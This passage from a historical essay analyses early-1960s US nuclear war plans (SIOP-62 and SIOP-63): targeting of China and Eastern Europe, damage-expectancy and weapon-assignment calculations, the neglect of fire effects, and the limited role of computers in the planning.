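The expected alliance was a reason to prepare an attack on China, but it did not justify including China in every attack the United States prepared. If China stayed neutral, the United States would bring it into the war by destroying its cities. Eisenhower had considered this possibility in 1959, so the planners did not have to think of it themselves.

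The argument about air defences was stronger for Eastern Europe. Many bombers would have to pass Soviet defences in Poland and neighbouring countries to reach the Soviet Union. The option to spare these countries therefore did not cover their defences, unless commanders learned of the decision early enough to change their plans before the execution hour. The Joint Chiefs also counted airfields and missile stores in Eastern Europe as threats in themselves, so some targets there were on the list regardless of the bombers' routes.

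Air defences explain much less about the targeting of China. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that an attack would kill 104 million people there. That was 16 percent of the population, compared with 54 percent in the Soviet Union, because China had fewer cities. Clearing a path to Soviet targets could hardly cause so many deaths. The estimate is close to the 100 million that Kistiakowsky had noted in Study 2009, which suggests the planners were meeting the standard they had been given.

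For Poland, the same report estimated 2,636,000 casualties, which may include the injured as well as the dead. According to Unredacted, Poland had Soviet air defence installations. If most of the casualties would have come from attacks on these installations, the option to strike only the defences in Poland would have saved relatively few people. In January 1962, Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs how the plan would affect Poland, but the government had not released their answer by 2011.

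Power's point about disruption was true of the plan he had, but the staff was able to build exceptions into the next plan when the guidance required them.

### Withholds, and China's long stay on the list

The October 1961 guidance for SIOP-63 required planners to make it possible, in every one of the plan's new options, to withhold attacks on China and on any or all of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies. The earlier guidance had not mentioned withholding attacks, so the staff had added the limited withholds in SIOP-62 themselves. By August 1962, according to Strategic Air Command's history, a president could exclude individual countries.

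The new provision had a lower priority than the full attack. Under their guidance, planners who could not reconcile a withhold with the rest of the schedule were to give precedence to the option for attacking everything after warning of a Soviet strike. China also remained a main target. The National Security Archive's *US nuclear war plan option sought destruction China Soviet Union viable societies* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review of the guidance from June 1964, when one option was still meant to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies.

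By then the alliance that had justified the single list was breaking down, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border. The 1971 plan still assigned about 600 weapons, about one in seven of those in its largest option, to a maximum attack on Chinese military and urban-industrial targets. The president could withhold the attack on China, Poland or Romania if that country was not in the war, or for other political or military reasons. He could also spare the main command centres in Moscow and Beijing to keep a line of communication open with Soviet and Chinese leaders.

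These withholds met Shoup's request for a prepared way to leave China out, but they did not shorten the list, because planners still assigned aiming points and weapons to countries the president might spare. The Pentagon could therefore keep the targets without deciding whether China was still an enemy in a war with the Soviet Union. It left that decision to the president, who might have only minutes to make it.

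According to Burr, American military planners kept China as a target until the early 1980s, about a decade after the opening to Beijing. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made his secret trip there in July 1971, but a review dated January 1972, by a committee he chaired, still discussed the advantages and risks of a "disarming strike" on China's nuclear forces. The Eastern European targets stayed in the plan until the review that began in 1989.

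## How damage requirements set the number of weapons

In April 1961 the full force had about three weapons for every aiming point. Planners could not count on any particular bomber or missile to reach its target, so they assigned several to make it likely that at least one would succeed. The number depended on the probability of success that the guidance required.

### The calculation

A weapon damages its target only if four things happen in turn. It has to survive until launch, work properly, get past the defences, and explode close enough and with enough force to do the required damage. The damage expectancy of a single weapon is the product of these four probabilities:

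p = P(survives before launch) × P(works) × P(penetrates) × P(damages the target)

The product can be low even if every factor is high. Four probabilities of 90 percent give only 66 percent.

If a planner assigns n weapons, each with the same p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The damage expectancy is the chance that at least one succeeds:

damage expectancy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula assumes that weapons fail independently, but they can fail together, for example if one enemy missile destroys several bombers at the same base. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the planners had dealt with this by "cross-targeting", which meant assigning each target a mix of delivery systems from different types of bases in different places. Cross-targeting brought the real odds closer to those the formula gave, but it could not help if the intelligence about a target's location was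 wrong.

Burr reports that in October 1960 the alert force's bombers and missiles had a 74.5 percent assurance of reaching their targets. If this figure applies to each weapon separately, and a weapon that arrives has an illustrative 80 percent chance of doing the required damage, then p, the chance that a single weapon arrives and does that damage, is 0.745 × 0.8, or about 0.6.

| Weapons assigned | Damage expectancy | Gain from the last weapon |
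|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6 points |
| 2 | 83.7% | 24.1 points |
| 3 | 93.4% | 9.7 points |
| 4 | 97.3% | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 98.9% | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

A requirement of 70 percent therefore takes two weapons, 90 percent takes three, 97 percent takes four and 99 percent takes six. Each extra weapon adds less certainty than the one before, so the last few percentage points take far more weapons per point than the earlier ones.

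### York's answer to McNamara

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, visited Omaha on 4 February 1961, about two weeks after taking office. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the Navy's chief representative on the planning staff, reported on the visit by cable. McNamara's questions about probabilities impressed Parker, but he thought McNamara knew little about the effects of nuclear weapons.

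According to Burr, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told McNamara that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force requirement. Raising the probability to 99 percent would double the requirement.

Both answers follow from the formula. Solving it for the number of weapons needed to reach a damage expectancy D gives:

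n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

When a planner compares two requirements for the same kind of weapon, the term with p cancels out. A 70 percent requirement takes about 0.52 times as many weapons as a 90 percent requirement (ln 0.3 / ln 0.1), and a 99 percent requirement takes exactly twice as many (ln 0.01 / ln 0.1). The number doubles because, if a group of weapons has a one in ten chance of failing, adding a second group of the same size reduces the chance that both fail to one in a hundred.

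York's ratios are averages over a large force, because planners can only assign whole weapons. In the example above, lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent saves one weapon out of three, rather than York's half. His ratios are exact when p is 0.7, because the three requirements then take one, two and four weapons.

McNamara also saw that if planners aimed four weapons at one point so that at least one would arrive, several probably would, and he thought the fallout could be "fantastic". At the 74.5 percent arrival rate, an average of about three of the four would arrive, and all four would arrive almost a third of the time.

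### The criteria of 1960

Censors removed much of the section on damage criteria from the Joint Staff's April 1960 draft of the guidance, but Burr has reconstructed its probable contents. Planners needed a 90 percent probability of achieving the required damage for each type of target: severe damage to nuclear targets, moderate damage to military and government control centres, and destruction of half the industrial floor space in urban-industrial targets. The guidance for SIOP-63 still required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear targets.

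Strategic Air Command recorded that SIOP-62's assurance of delivery averaged 85 percent, against the required minimum of 75 percent. By York's method, going from 75 to 85 percent takes about 37 percent more weapons. This figure is rough because it treats an average as if it applied to every target.

Part of the excess may have come from rounding up to whole weapons. A single weapon with a 74.5 percent chance of arriving just misses a 75 percent minimum, while two have a 93.5 percent chance that at least one arrives. But planners also chose much higher levels for some targets. In November 1960 Admiral Burke complained that 202 aiming points, probably mostly nuclear targets, had an assurance of 97 percent. According to Kaplan, the planners later reduced the 97 percent group to seven points but gave another 215 points 95 percent. This was a small concession, because either level takes three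 weapons at the arrival rate of October 1960, and the number of points at 95 percent or above had risen from 202 to 222.

The guidance allowed all of this because it set no maximum. Burke thought the staff's interpretation of assurance had produced "extremely high levels". An average of 85 percent was within the 75 to 90 percent range that Study 2009 had considered, but 95 and 97 percent were above it.

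### How the margins multiplied

Assurance of delivery was only one of the safety margins. A cautious planner could also underestimate his weapons at every stage, and these underestimates multiply. Suppose a weapon's true chance of success is 95 percent at each of the four stages, or 81 percent overall. Two such weapons meet a 90 percent requirement. If the planner assumes 85 percent at each stage, his estimate of the overall chance falls to 52 percent and he needs four. If his superiors then raise the requirement to 99 percent, he needs seven, although three would be enough at the true rate.

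The Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives in Omaha thought the staff had made this kind of error. They complained that the staff assigned the enemy a high probability of success and American forces a low one, and they called the resulting requirements "unrealistic". The staff had good reasons for some of its low estimates for American forces. About 22 percent of the force, carrying 16 percent of the weapons, could not operate reliably in bad weather or darkness. The planners therefore lowered these crews' estimated chance of finding the target, which increased the number of weapons needed.

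The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the plan had no specific factor for the survival of American bases. In effect, it assumed that they would all survive, which made the first term in the formula 1. But a staff study late in 1961 found that enemy action was the most important cause of losses before launch, so after a Soviet surprise attack, far fewer weapons might have arrived than the planned assurance implied. This partly offsets the complaint that the staff was too pessimistic.

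The omission would not have mattered in a preemptive strike, because the bombers and missiles would have left before the enemy could destroy them. With the full force available, the extra weapons would have been least necessary, so the criteria were most excessive for the largest attack in the plan.

A strict damage criterion could also lead planners to choose larger weapons, since greater explosive power makes a weapon that arrives more likely to do the required damage. In October 1960 a naval investigation found that the planners were calculating with a fixed average yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

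### Three weapons for Nagasaki

McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki under its own criteria. The staff's answer was three 80-kiloton weapons. York suggested a total of one megaton instead. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 22 kilotons, so the staff's total was about 11 times that and York's about 45 times.

Planners assigned three weapons partly in case some failed to arrive. At the 1960 arrival rate, slightly more than two would have reached the city on average. But even one would have been nearly four times as powerful as the original bomb.

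The rest of the difference came from the definition of damage. Burke pointed out that some facilities at Hiroshima could no longer operate and were never repaired, yet they would not have met the staff's criteria. The planners were measuring structural damage, although the purpose of the attack was to stop the facility from working.

Admiral Harry Felt, head of the Pacific Command, made the same comparison in January 1961. He thought it showed the "extremes to which we have gone in our plans", and he believed the United States could reach its objectives with much less destruction. He also worried about fallout on friendly countries and American forces. With about 3,400 weapons in the full force, he wrote, "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy".

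The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared the effects of one high-yield and one low-yield weapon on industrial facilities and found that the alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the specified level of damage. This did not answer Burke and Felt, who objected to the level itself. The study also considered only one weapon per facility, although the plan often assigned several.

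### Effects that counted as zero

Burke objected that the staff counted no damage from weapons that missed, although, as he wrote, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Counting a miss as zero was reasonable if the only question was whether a particular missile site would survive, but it was certain to underestimate the attack's total effects.

The staff also left out damage from weapons aimed at neighbouring points. In the earlier example, a target needs three weapons to meet a 90 percent requirement. If explosions nearby already have a 50 percent chance of destroying it, two weapons aimed at it are enough, because they raise the total chance to 92 percent. The Atlantic Command wanted the next plan to consider these overlapping effects. Doing so would have saved the most weapons where aiming points were close together.

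Radiation did not count towards damage either, but the planners did calculate fallout to protect friendly countries. For that calculation they assumed that only one weapon would reach each aiming point, as Strategic Air Command noted in its list of criticisms. Yet they counted on several weapons when they worked out the chance of success. They also ignored fallout from Soviet weapons.

Captain John Morse, a former atomic planner for the European Command, told officials about this problem in February 1957, before the SIOP existed. He wrote that the secondary effects of large weapons might equal or exceed the primary damage. His letter, which Burr (2004) summarises in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, cited a Pentagon study which had found that smaller weapons could achieve the desired destruction if planners counted all the effects. Morse said the Pentagon had suppressed the study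 and destroyed every copy.

### Why the planners ignored fire

Fire was probably the most important omission. The heat from a nuclear explosion ignites paper, wood and fabric over a wide area, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical circuits. If enough fires merge, they can form a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and burns almost everything within it. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research organisation, expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm out to four miles.

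In late 1960, Secretary of Defense Gates, Burke and Eisenhower's science adviser all raised the issue of counting only blast damage. Gates had an aide write to General Power that this practice might have increased weapon requirements "unrealistically". Burke told his admirals that there would certainly be many firestorms beyond the area of blast damage.

The staff replied, in a study of damage criteria dated 3 June 1961, that the spread of fire depended on many conditions and that firestorms "may or may not occur". As evidence, they cited Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, and Nagasaki, which they believed had not. Theodore Postol, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later disputed this example, arguing that Nagasaki also had a mass fire, which the sides of its valley had channelled like a fireplace.

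Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) attributes the omission to the way organisations define their problems. The Air Force's wartime bombing studies had concentrated on blast, and after the war it employed specialists who knew how to predict blast. By the early 1950s they had a system of "vulnerability numbers" for estimating how different structures would respond. Nuclear tests that decade improved the system, and the testers tried to keep fire from interfering with their measurements. Before a test in March 1953, for example, they made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could watch the blast destroy it.

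Each improvement in predicting blast made fire look less predictable by comparison, and so less worth researching. Eden calls this way of thinking the "blast damage frame". The specialists knew that cities would burn, but they left fire damage out of the calculation because they had no estimate of it that they trusted.

In June 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small, working for the Defense Nuclear Agency, argued that "fire damage can be predicted with useful consistency". They reasoned that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large fire does not depend on any single one spreading. They thought the predictions could be as reliable as those for blast. Brode's group later developed a method that planners could have used in the SIOP. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research. He did not think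 fire was predictable, and told Eden that "fire is gravy", a bonus that nobody needed to measure.

### The dispute over Eden's physics

Eden's book opens with a scenario in which a 300-kiloton weapon explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and sets fire to 40 to 65 square miles. She writes that mass fires double the damage from modern weapons, which she calls a "very conservative estimate." A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast, which would mean four to twenty-five times the area. This wide range gives some support to the planners' complaint about uncertainty.

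The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, objected that Eden had chosen an explosion too close to the ground. A higher one would have spread the blast further and made fire look less important. He said survey maps of Hiroshima showed a larger area destroyed by blast than by fire, and that reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not exist until the 1980s. He also accused her of alleging a conspiracy.

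Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, defended Eden and acknowledged that she had relied heavily on his work. He thought a low burst was a reasonable choice against a building with important rooms underground. The Hiroshima surveyors had instructions to measure blast, he wrote, and some were annoyed that fire had interfered. He had seen no conspiracy, but civil engineers had helped develop the targeting method without comparable fire experts. He called Eden's findings "arguable" but "difficult to refute".

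In his reply, also in *Book Review on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) apologised for misstating the yields and heights in her example. He maintained that a fair comparison with Hiroshima needed a burst at about 5,000 feet, but accepted that the targeting agencies had not changed for five decades, "even when new and good information was provided".

Zimmerman and Brode disagreed less about SIOP-62 than this exchange suggests. Zimmerman's rule of thumb was that blast dominates for weapons of tens of kilotons, perhaps up to 100, and that larger weapons are mainly useful for starting fires. The average weapon in the staff's calculations was far larger than 100 kilotons. Brode thought the rule was oversimplified, but both men's views imply that the planners had left out a major effect of their largest weapons.

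More recent work suggests that fire is partly predictable. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) treats fire as a key result of a nuclear explosion, but says a firestorm needs enough fuel, favourable weather and widespread ignition. Estimates of the fuel in American residential areas range from 7.7 kilograms per square metre in the South to 23.3 in the Northeast. With less fuel, the wind may instead drive a fire forward along a front. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* adds that tests have given contradictory results on how far the blast wave puts out fires started by the heat. The staff was therefore right in 1961 that it could not guarantee a firestorm in a particular city. It had much less reason to count fire damage as zero, because even an uncertain effect changes the calculation.

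In the earlier example, a weapon that arrives has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target by blast. If fire also destroyed three in five of the targets that survive the blast, that chance would rise to 92 percent, and meeting a 90 percent requirement would take two weapons instead of three.

This saving would not have applied to every target, because fire can destroy a factory or an office building but cannot crater a runway or break open a buried missile silo. Only about 151 of the 1,060 aiming points in SIOP-62 were urban-industrial, although some military targets, such as depots and headquarters, could also burn. Eden's conclusion that the United States built far more warheads than its plans needed is therefore more convincing for cities than for the whole arsenal.

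Neither counting fire damage nor accepting York's 70 percent would by itself have made SIOP-62 smaller. Its planners had to find a use for every committed weapon, so they could have moved any they saved to other targets.

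## How weapons were assigned to targets, and how much of it was computed

A planner can use the damage formula to work out how many weapons a single target needs, but needs another method to divide a limited stock among a thousand targets of different importance. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, call this the weapon–target assignment problem. They began publishing on it in the late 1950s, shortly before the work on SIOP-62.

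### The assignment problem

Suppose a country has several types of weapon, and W_i is its stock of type i. For each target j, the planner needs three more quantities:

- V_j is the value he places on destroying the target.
- p_ij is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it.
- x_ij is the number of weapons of type i that he sends there.

The values and probabilities are given, and he chooses the x_ij to

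minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

The product Π_i is the chance that target j survives every weapon sent against it, if the weapons fail independently. Multiplying it by V_j gives the value the planner expects to survive at that target, and Σ_j adds up these values over all targets. The planner cannot send more weapons of any type than he has, so Σ_j x_ij ≤ W_i for every i, and each x_ij must be a whole number.

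In *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), the economist Alan Manne showed that a linear version of the problem, which was much easier to solve, usually came close to the right answer. A year later, den Broeder and colleagues showed that when all the weapons are identical, a planner can find the best possible plan by assigning them one at a time, each to the target where it adds the most expected damage. This works because each further weapon on a target adds less than the one before.

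For example, take two identical weapons with p = 0.6 and a target A worth 10 points. The first weapon aimed at A destroys 6 points on average. A second would destroy 60 percent of the remaining 4, or 2.4 points. If target B is worth 3, a weapon there destroys only 1.8 points, so both weapons should go to A. If B is worth 5, a weapon there destroys 3 points, so each target should get one.

| Value of B | Expected surviving value, both weapons on A | Expected surviving value, one on each | Better plan |
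|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | Both on A |
| 5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | One on each |

The best plan changes when the value assigned to B passes 4, even though the weapons, the targets and the odds stay the same.

Hugh Everett, a physicist who worked on nuclear war for the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, published a method in 1963 that also handles several types of weapon. It uses Lagrange multipliers, which here set the minimum target value, in points, that a weapon of each type must destroy. The planner considers each target separately and sends a weapon only if it would destroy more than the minimum for its type. If the targets together need more weapons than he has, he raises the minimum. With B worth 3 and a minimum of 2 points, A gets two weapons and B gets none, as before. Everett proved that no other plan using the same weapons would destroy more value, although with several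 types the method may not use up every stock exactly.

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to find the best plan in every case without the work growing enormously as the numbers of weapons and targets rise. There are about 10^26 ways to assign 20 different weapons to 20 targets. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2007) describes even problems of this size as beyond earlier exact methods. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, which summarises a research report, notes that exact algorithms have solved the problem. Most researchers, however, look for nearly optimal answers they can find quickly.

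The proof is less of an obstacle for a war planner than it sounds, because a nearly optimal plan for thousands of weapons wastes few of them. Errors in the values and probabilities probably matter far more than this waste.

### A fixed requirement for every target

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the SIOP-62 planners instead scheduled weapons against each aiming point until they reached the assurance they wanted there. A target's importance could affect that level of assurance, but the planners did not have to consider whether the last weapon assigned to one target would be more useful against another.

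Suppose the guidance in the example requires a 90 percent chance of destroying each target. Two weapons give 84 percent and three give 93.6 percent, so A and B need three each. The planner needs six weapons whether B is worth 5 points, 3 points or almost nothing. If he has two, he will report that he is four short. A planner who instead assigns each weapon where it adds most would find the best use for the two he has and report no shortage.

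Even with six weapons and B worth 3, this second planner would send four to A and two to B. If he also required each weapon to destroy at least one point of value, he would send two to A and one to B, and keep the other three. A planner who has to meet a fixed percentage has no such reason to stop early on a minor target.

Naval officers saw that this way of planning would create a demand for more forces. Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn, a Navy planner, wrote *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (Blackburn, 1960) to win the Army over to the Navy's side. He argued that the staff had produced an "open ended capabilities plan" instead of a minimum list. He thought the staff's methods would require 300 to 500 kilotons to cause the damage that 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima, and he urged the Army to consider what this meant for weapon requirements. He also admitted that the Navy had incomplete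 documents.

In December Burke gave his admirals the same warning about force levels and added that the target list would affect which types of weapon the country bought.

### What a target was worth

According to Burke, the planners began with two SAC systems for giving points to targets. ALFA points measured the worth of military installations and control centres, and BRAVO points measured the worth of cities and industry. The optimum mix required both kinds of target on one list, but the planners found the two systems mathematically incompatible. They therefore combined the two into new OMEGA points, which Burke called an arbitrary judgement with "no real mathematical validity".

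If A in the example is an airfield and B is a factory, the planner needs to know how many BRAVO points equal one ALFA point to choose between the two plans. No calculation could supply this rate, because it depends on what the war is for. A president who wanted to limit damage to the United States would value the airfield more, while one who wanted to paralyse the Soviet economy would value the factory more.

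The Army also called the point values "arbitrary", and the Navy complained that the system served SAC's needs better than those of other commands. SAC and the Navy both started work on new systems, the Navy at its David Taylor Model Basin research centre. In April 1961 the Joint Chiefs ordered the planning staff to study improvements for the next plan.

Gerry Miller recalled in an American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview that the 1960 guidance ranked the target categories, with urban-industrial targets first. He said planners had to assure the destruction of a set share of those targets before assigning weapons to anything else. Burr concluded that the final policy had no ranking, which is more reliable because Miller was speaking 26 years later and may have been thinking of later guidance.

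### Odds set by committee

The probabilities in the calculation also depended on judgement. Strategic Air Command's history records how the staff's Policy Committee argued over them in late 1961, while preparing SIOP-63.

A working committee proposed that planners assume 2.7 percent of missile warheads would fail to explode. SAC's representative wanted 5 percent, but General Power, as director, chose the lower figure. For bombs, the committee proposed 2 percent and SAC again wanted 5. Power agreed with SAC, because bomber crews might make procedural mistakes. Estimates of how far certain bombers would miss their targets ranged from 600 to 3,000 feet, and Power let each command use its own figure.

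Two other decisions had larger effects. In SIOP-62, planners assumed that 1 percent of aircraft would be lost for every 100 nautical miles they flew through areas where the defences were unknown. They assumed another 1 percent for every 100 miles of low-level flight, because of unknown hazards, and called this the "clobber factor". For SIOP-63, Power halved the first rate and dropped the second. The assumed chance of losing the same bomber on a low-level flight of 1,000 miles through the same unknown defences fell from almost 20 percent to 5 percent.

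Power had little evidence to settle such questions, since nobody had fought a war of this kind. He dropped the clobber factor because he thought it was too difficult to determine accurately. A computer could multiply the committee's estimates quickly, but the result would be no more reliable than the estimates themselves.

### Routes, corridors and timing

In the assignment problem, p_ij is a fixed number, but in the SIOP a bomber's chance of reaching its target depended on whether earlier weapons had opened a corridor through the air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described this approach as "bomb as you go". Where the defences were too extensive for this, the planners had the bombers fly low instead.

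An air defence site was therefore valuable mainly because of the bombers that would pass it. If planners rerouted those bombers, they had less reason to attack the site. Cross-targeting and the limits on fallout also made the assignments depend on one another. Burke reported that the staff had "juggled" the plan several times, changing weapons and methods of delivery, to reduce the fallout at selected points. Planners could not solve the formula first and add the routes afterwards, because the routes and the other weapons changed the formula's inputs.

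The planners then had to set the times so that forces from 112 bases did not destroy one another. SAC at first wanted two reference hours, one for the order to execute the plan and another for the operation itself, with 15 minutes between them. The Joint Staff wanted a single execution hour. According to Burr, SAC agreed to this on condition that planners still allowed for the 15 minutes.

Strategic Air Command's history describes how the staff planned a single sortie for SIOP-63:

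1. A planner chose a sortie and took an aiming point from the priority list.
2. He studied the enemy's defences and drew a preliminary route.
3. If the aircraft or missile could meet the demands of the route, he tentatively committed it.
4. He reduced its chance of success to allow for failures and other difficulties.
5. If the result was too low, he looked for improvements to the flight.
6. If it still failed, he chose another sortie for the aiming point and, if possible, another aiming point for the sortie.

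The staff assigned SAC and Polaris missiles first, then bombers and other forces on alert, then forces that needed time to prepare, and finally forces from the overseas commands. This was a sensible way to find a workable plan, but not necessarily the best one, because an early assignment might use up a weapon that would have been more effective against another target. The planners kept recalculating the expected damage at each aiming point, but the history does not describe them comparing one complete plan with another.

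After matching the forces to the targets, the planners recorded each sortie on machine-processed cards. X cards listed the vehicle, weapon, target, refuelling and delivery tactics. Y cards described the route, including the corridor, the entry point, the main turning points and the base where the crew would land. The commands used the cards to prepare flight plans from take-off to landing, and sent them back to Omaha in late May 1962. The staff checked the data and used a computer to resolve conflicts between arrival times. They then produced the strike timing sheets and distributed them as Annex F of the plan.

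### The Navy's inquiry into SAC's computers

SAC's computers had helped it win control of the planning. In June 1960 the Air Force argued that whoever prepared the target list needed "electronic computing machines of considerable capacity". Gates made the same argument to Eisenhower.

Two months after the staff began work, Blackburn had SAC's methods investigated. In a memorandum of 26 October 1960, which Burr summarises, he concluded that SAC used computers for "less than 5% of the targeting function". Staff members handled most of the data by hand and assumed that every weapon would explode at ground level.

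It is unclear whether the 5 percent referred to steps, working hours or decisions. The Navy had also just lost the argument over who should write the plan, so it had a reason to look for a low number. But Kistiakowsky, a second visitor who belonged to neither service, reached a similar conclusion after briefings in Omaha from 3 to 5 November. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he wrote that the staff made "extensive use" of computers, but that so many steps involved judgement that the point system and the calculations based on it were "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two very important aspects of the plan by machine and then redone them by judgement, so the machine results were "in effect not used".

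These accounts are compatible, because a staff can run many calculations on a computer and still make its main decisions by hand. Power objected that Kistiakowsky's report showed unfamiliarity with the staff's procedures, but the Atlantic Command's representative in Omaha essentially agreed with the report.

Kistiakowsky thought the weak calculations did little harm to a plan for the whole alert force, because that force had so many weapons. He worried more about plans for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. If planners assigned those weapons inefficiently, they would underestimate what the force could do and might take this as "evidence" that the country needed more weapons. He recommended better mathematical methods and help from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, where Everett worked.

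By SIOP-63, the staff had divided the work between people and computers roughly as follows, according to Strategic Air Command's history.

| Stage | Work by computer | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Storing data, grouping installations and placing aiming points | Setting the criteria and deciding what counted as strategic |
| Matching forces to targets | None described | Choosing sorties, aiming points, routes and tactics |
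| Flight plans | Processing the X and Y cards | Planning each flight in the commands |
| Timing | Resolving conflicts between arrival times | Checking the data beforehand |

Matching weapons to targets took from 10 January to 19 April 1962. The plan that came into force that August had about 2,000 bombers and missiles, so the staff matched an average of about 20 a day, and many of the aircraft needed different targets for different options. Some of the data processing can therefore fairly be called automated, but not the planning as a whole. When Twining called for "automatic execution" in 1959, he was referring to how the forces would carry out the plan, not how the staff would write it.

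### Computing after 1962

Computers had other uses in air warfare, which can make the planning look more automated than it was. In the late 1950s SAC tested an IBM computer in its underground control centre. According to a history released by the U.S. Department of Defense, the computer proved useful for command and control, but SAC had serious trouble combining it with manual methods of communicating and displaying information. CriticalPast's caption to a 1962 film describes the ceremony at which SAC put a newer computer, an IBM 7090, into service, but does not link the computer to the SIOP.

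Air Force intelligence used computers to study possible attacks. Outten Clinard described the large amounts of data this involved in one of the *Developments in Air Targeting* articles in the CIA's journal. A later article in the series reports that a program called the Air Battle Model was in constant use for comparing different sets of targets. Analysts could use such a model to decide which kind of attack looked best, but somebody still had to assign and route the individual weapons.

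Much less is public about the planning software of the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers kept publishing methods for assigning weapons, including one in 1997 for the Arsenal Exchange Model, a program for analysing nuclear exchanges. These publications show what was mathematically possible, but they are not evidence that the SIOP's planners used the methods. Research also continued on how to change targets quickly. *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson, 1982) reported on more than three years of work at RAND for the Defense Nuclear Agency.

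The size of the later plans suggests that computers took over more of the work. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) reports that the SIOP had about 16,000 targets in the mid-1980s. A staff using the methods of 1962 probably could not have kept so many targets, weapons and flight times consistent. But this is an inference from the workload, and it does not show whether a program chose the assignments or only checked people's choices.

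The best evidence from the end of the period is SAC's Phoenix Study of 1991, which examined how many weapons the United States would need in future. Kristensen found that the study used rules of thumb based on SAC's past targeting data. One rule allowed 20 warheads for every eight aiming points, or 2.5 each, compared with about three each in SIOP-62. The study assumed that any weapon that arrived would generally do the required damage, so the extra warheads were mainly there to replace those that failed on the way.

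Planning was still slow in 1992, despite better computers. Kristensen describes the system that SAC's successor inherited that year as "monolithic and time-consuming", and its reformers wanted one that could respond quickly to new presidential guidance. He also argues that with more precise guidance and lower damage requirements, the United States could keep a credible deterrent with many fewer weapons. A president or his officials would have to make those changes, however good the software was.

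## The first attempt at options: SIOP-63

Kennedy did not want his only choices to be "inglorious retreat or unlimited retaliation" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*). His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, hoped that a nuclear war could be fought in stages. American forces would first attack the enemy's military forces but not its cities. They would hold other weapons in reserve to threaten Soviet cities, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities and negotiate. McNamara explained this "no cities" strategy to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962, claiming only that it gave "hope of minimizing damage".

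### The 1961 memorandum and the Joint Chiefs' reply

Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric sent the first formal request to the Joint Chiefs on 5 May 1961, in a memorandum with a draft of a new national security policy attached. According to Burr, Daniel Ellsberg, who then worked in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, drafted the memorandum. McNamara and Gilpatric wanted options for keeping a reserve out of the first attack, sparing cities and government centres, and leaving out one or more countries.

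General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman, answered for the Joint Chiefs in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961). The chiefs accepted the aims of greater control and less unnecessary destruction, but thought that a policy of controlled response with "negotiating pauses" would weaken deterrence and increase the risk of defeat. They made the arguments about simplicity, vulnerable reserves and targets close to cities that they would repeat to Kennedy in September. They added that intelligence on some important military targets was poor, and that the policy would work only if the enemy developed the means to follow a similar one.

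The chiefs promised a few new options in SIOP-63, but asked for no definitive action until the government approved the new national security policy, which it never did. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House thought the draft policy dealt inadequately with the problems of counterforce. McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth "six-eight weeks of arguing".

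General Power, the director of the planning staff, saw no need for new instructions. In July he told the chiefs that if none arrived by 1 August, he could go ahead with the old ones. The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October.

### Kaysen's plan for Berlin

Meanwhile, SIOP-62 was the only plan Kennedy had, and a war over Berlin seemed possible. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded a German peace treaty by December. If the Soviets blocked access to West Berlin, American contingency plans called for increasingly large ground operations to restore it.

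Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, asked what would happen if these operations failed. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he doubted that a president would respond to the defeat of three divisions by executing SIOP-62. The alert force alone was expected to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population. An attack on that scale would also give the Soviets warning, and they would almost certainly retaliate, probably against American and European cities.

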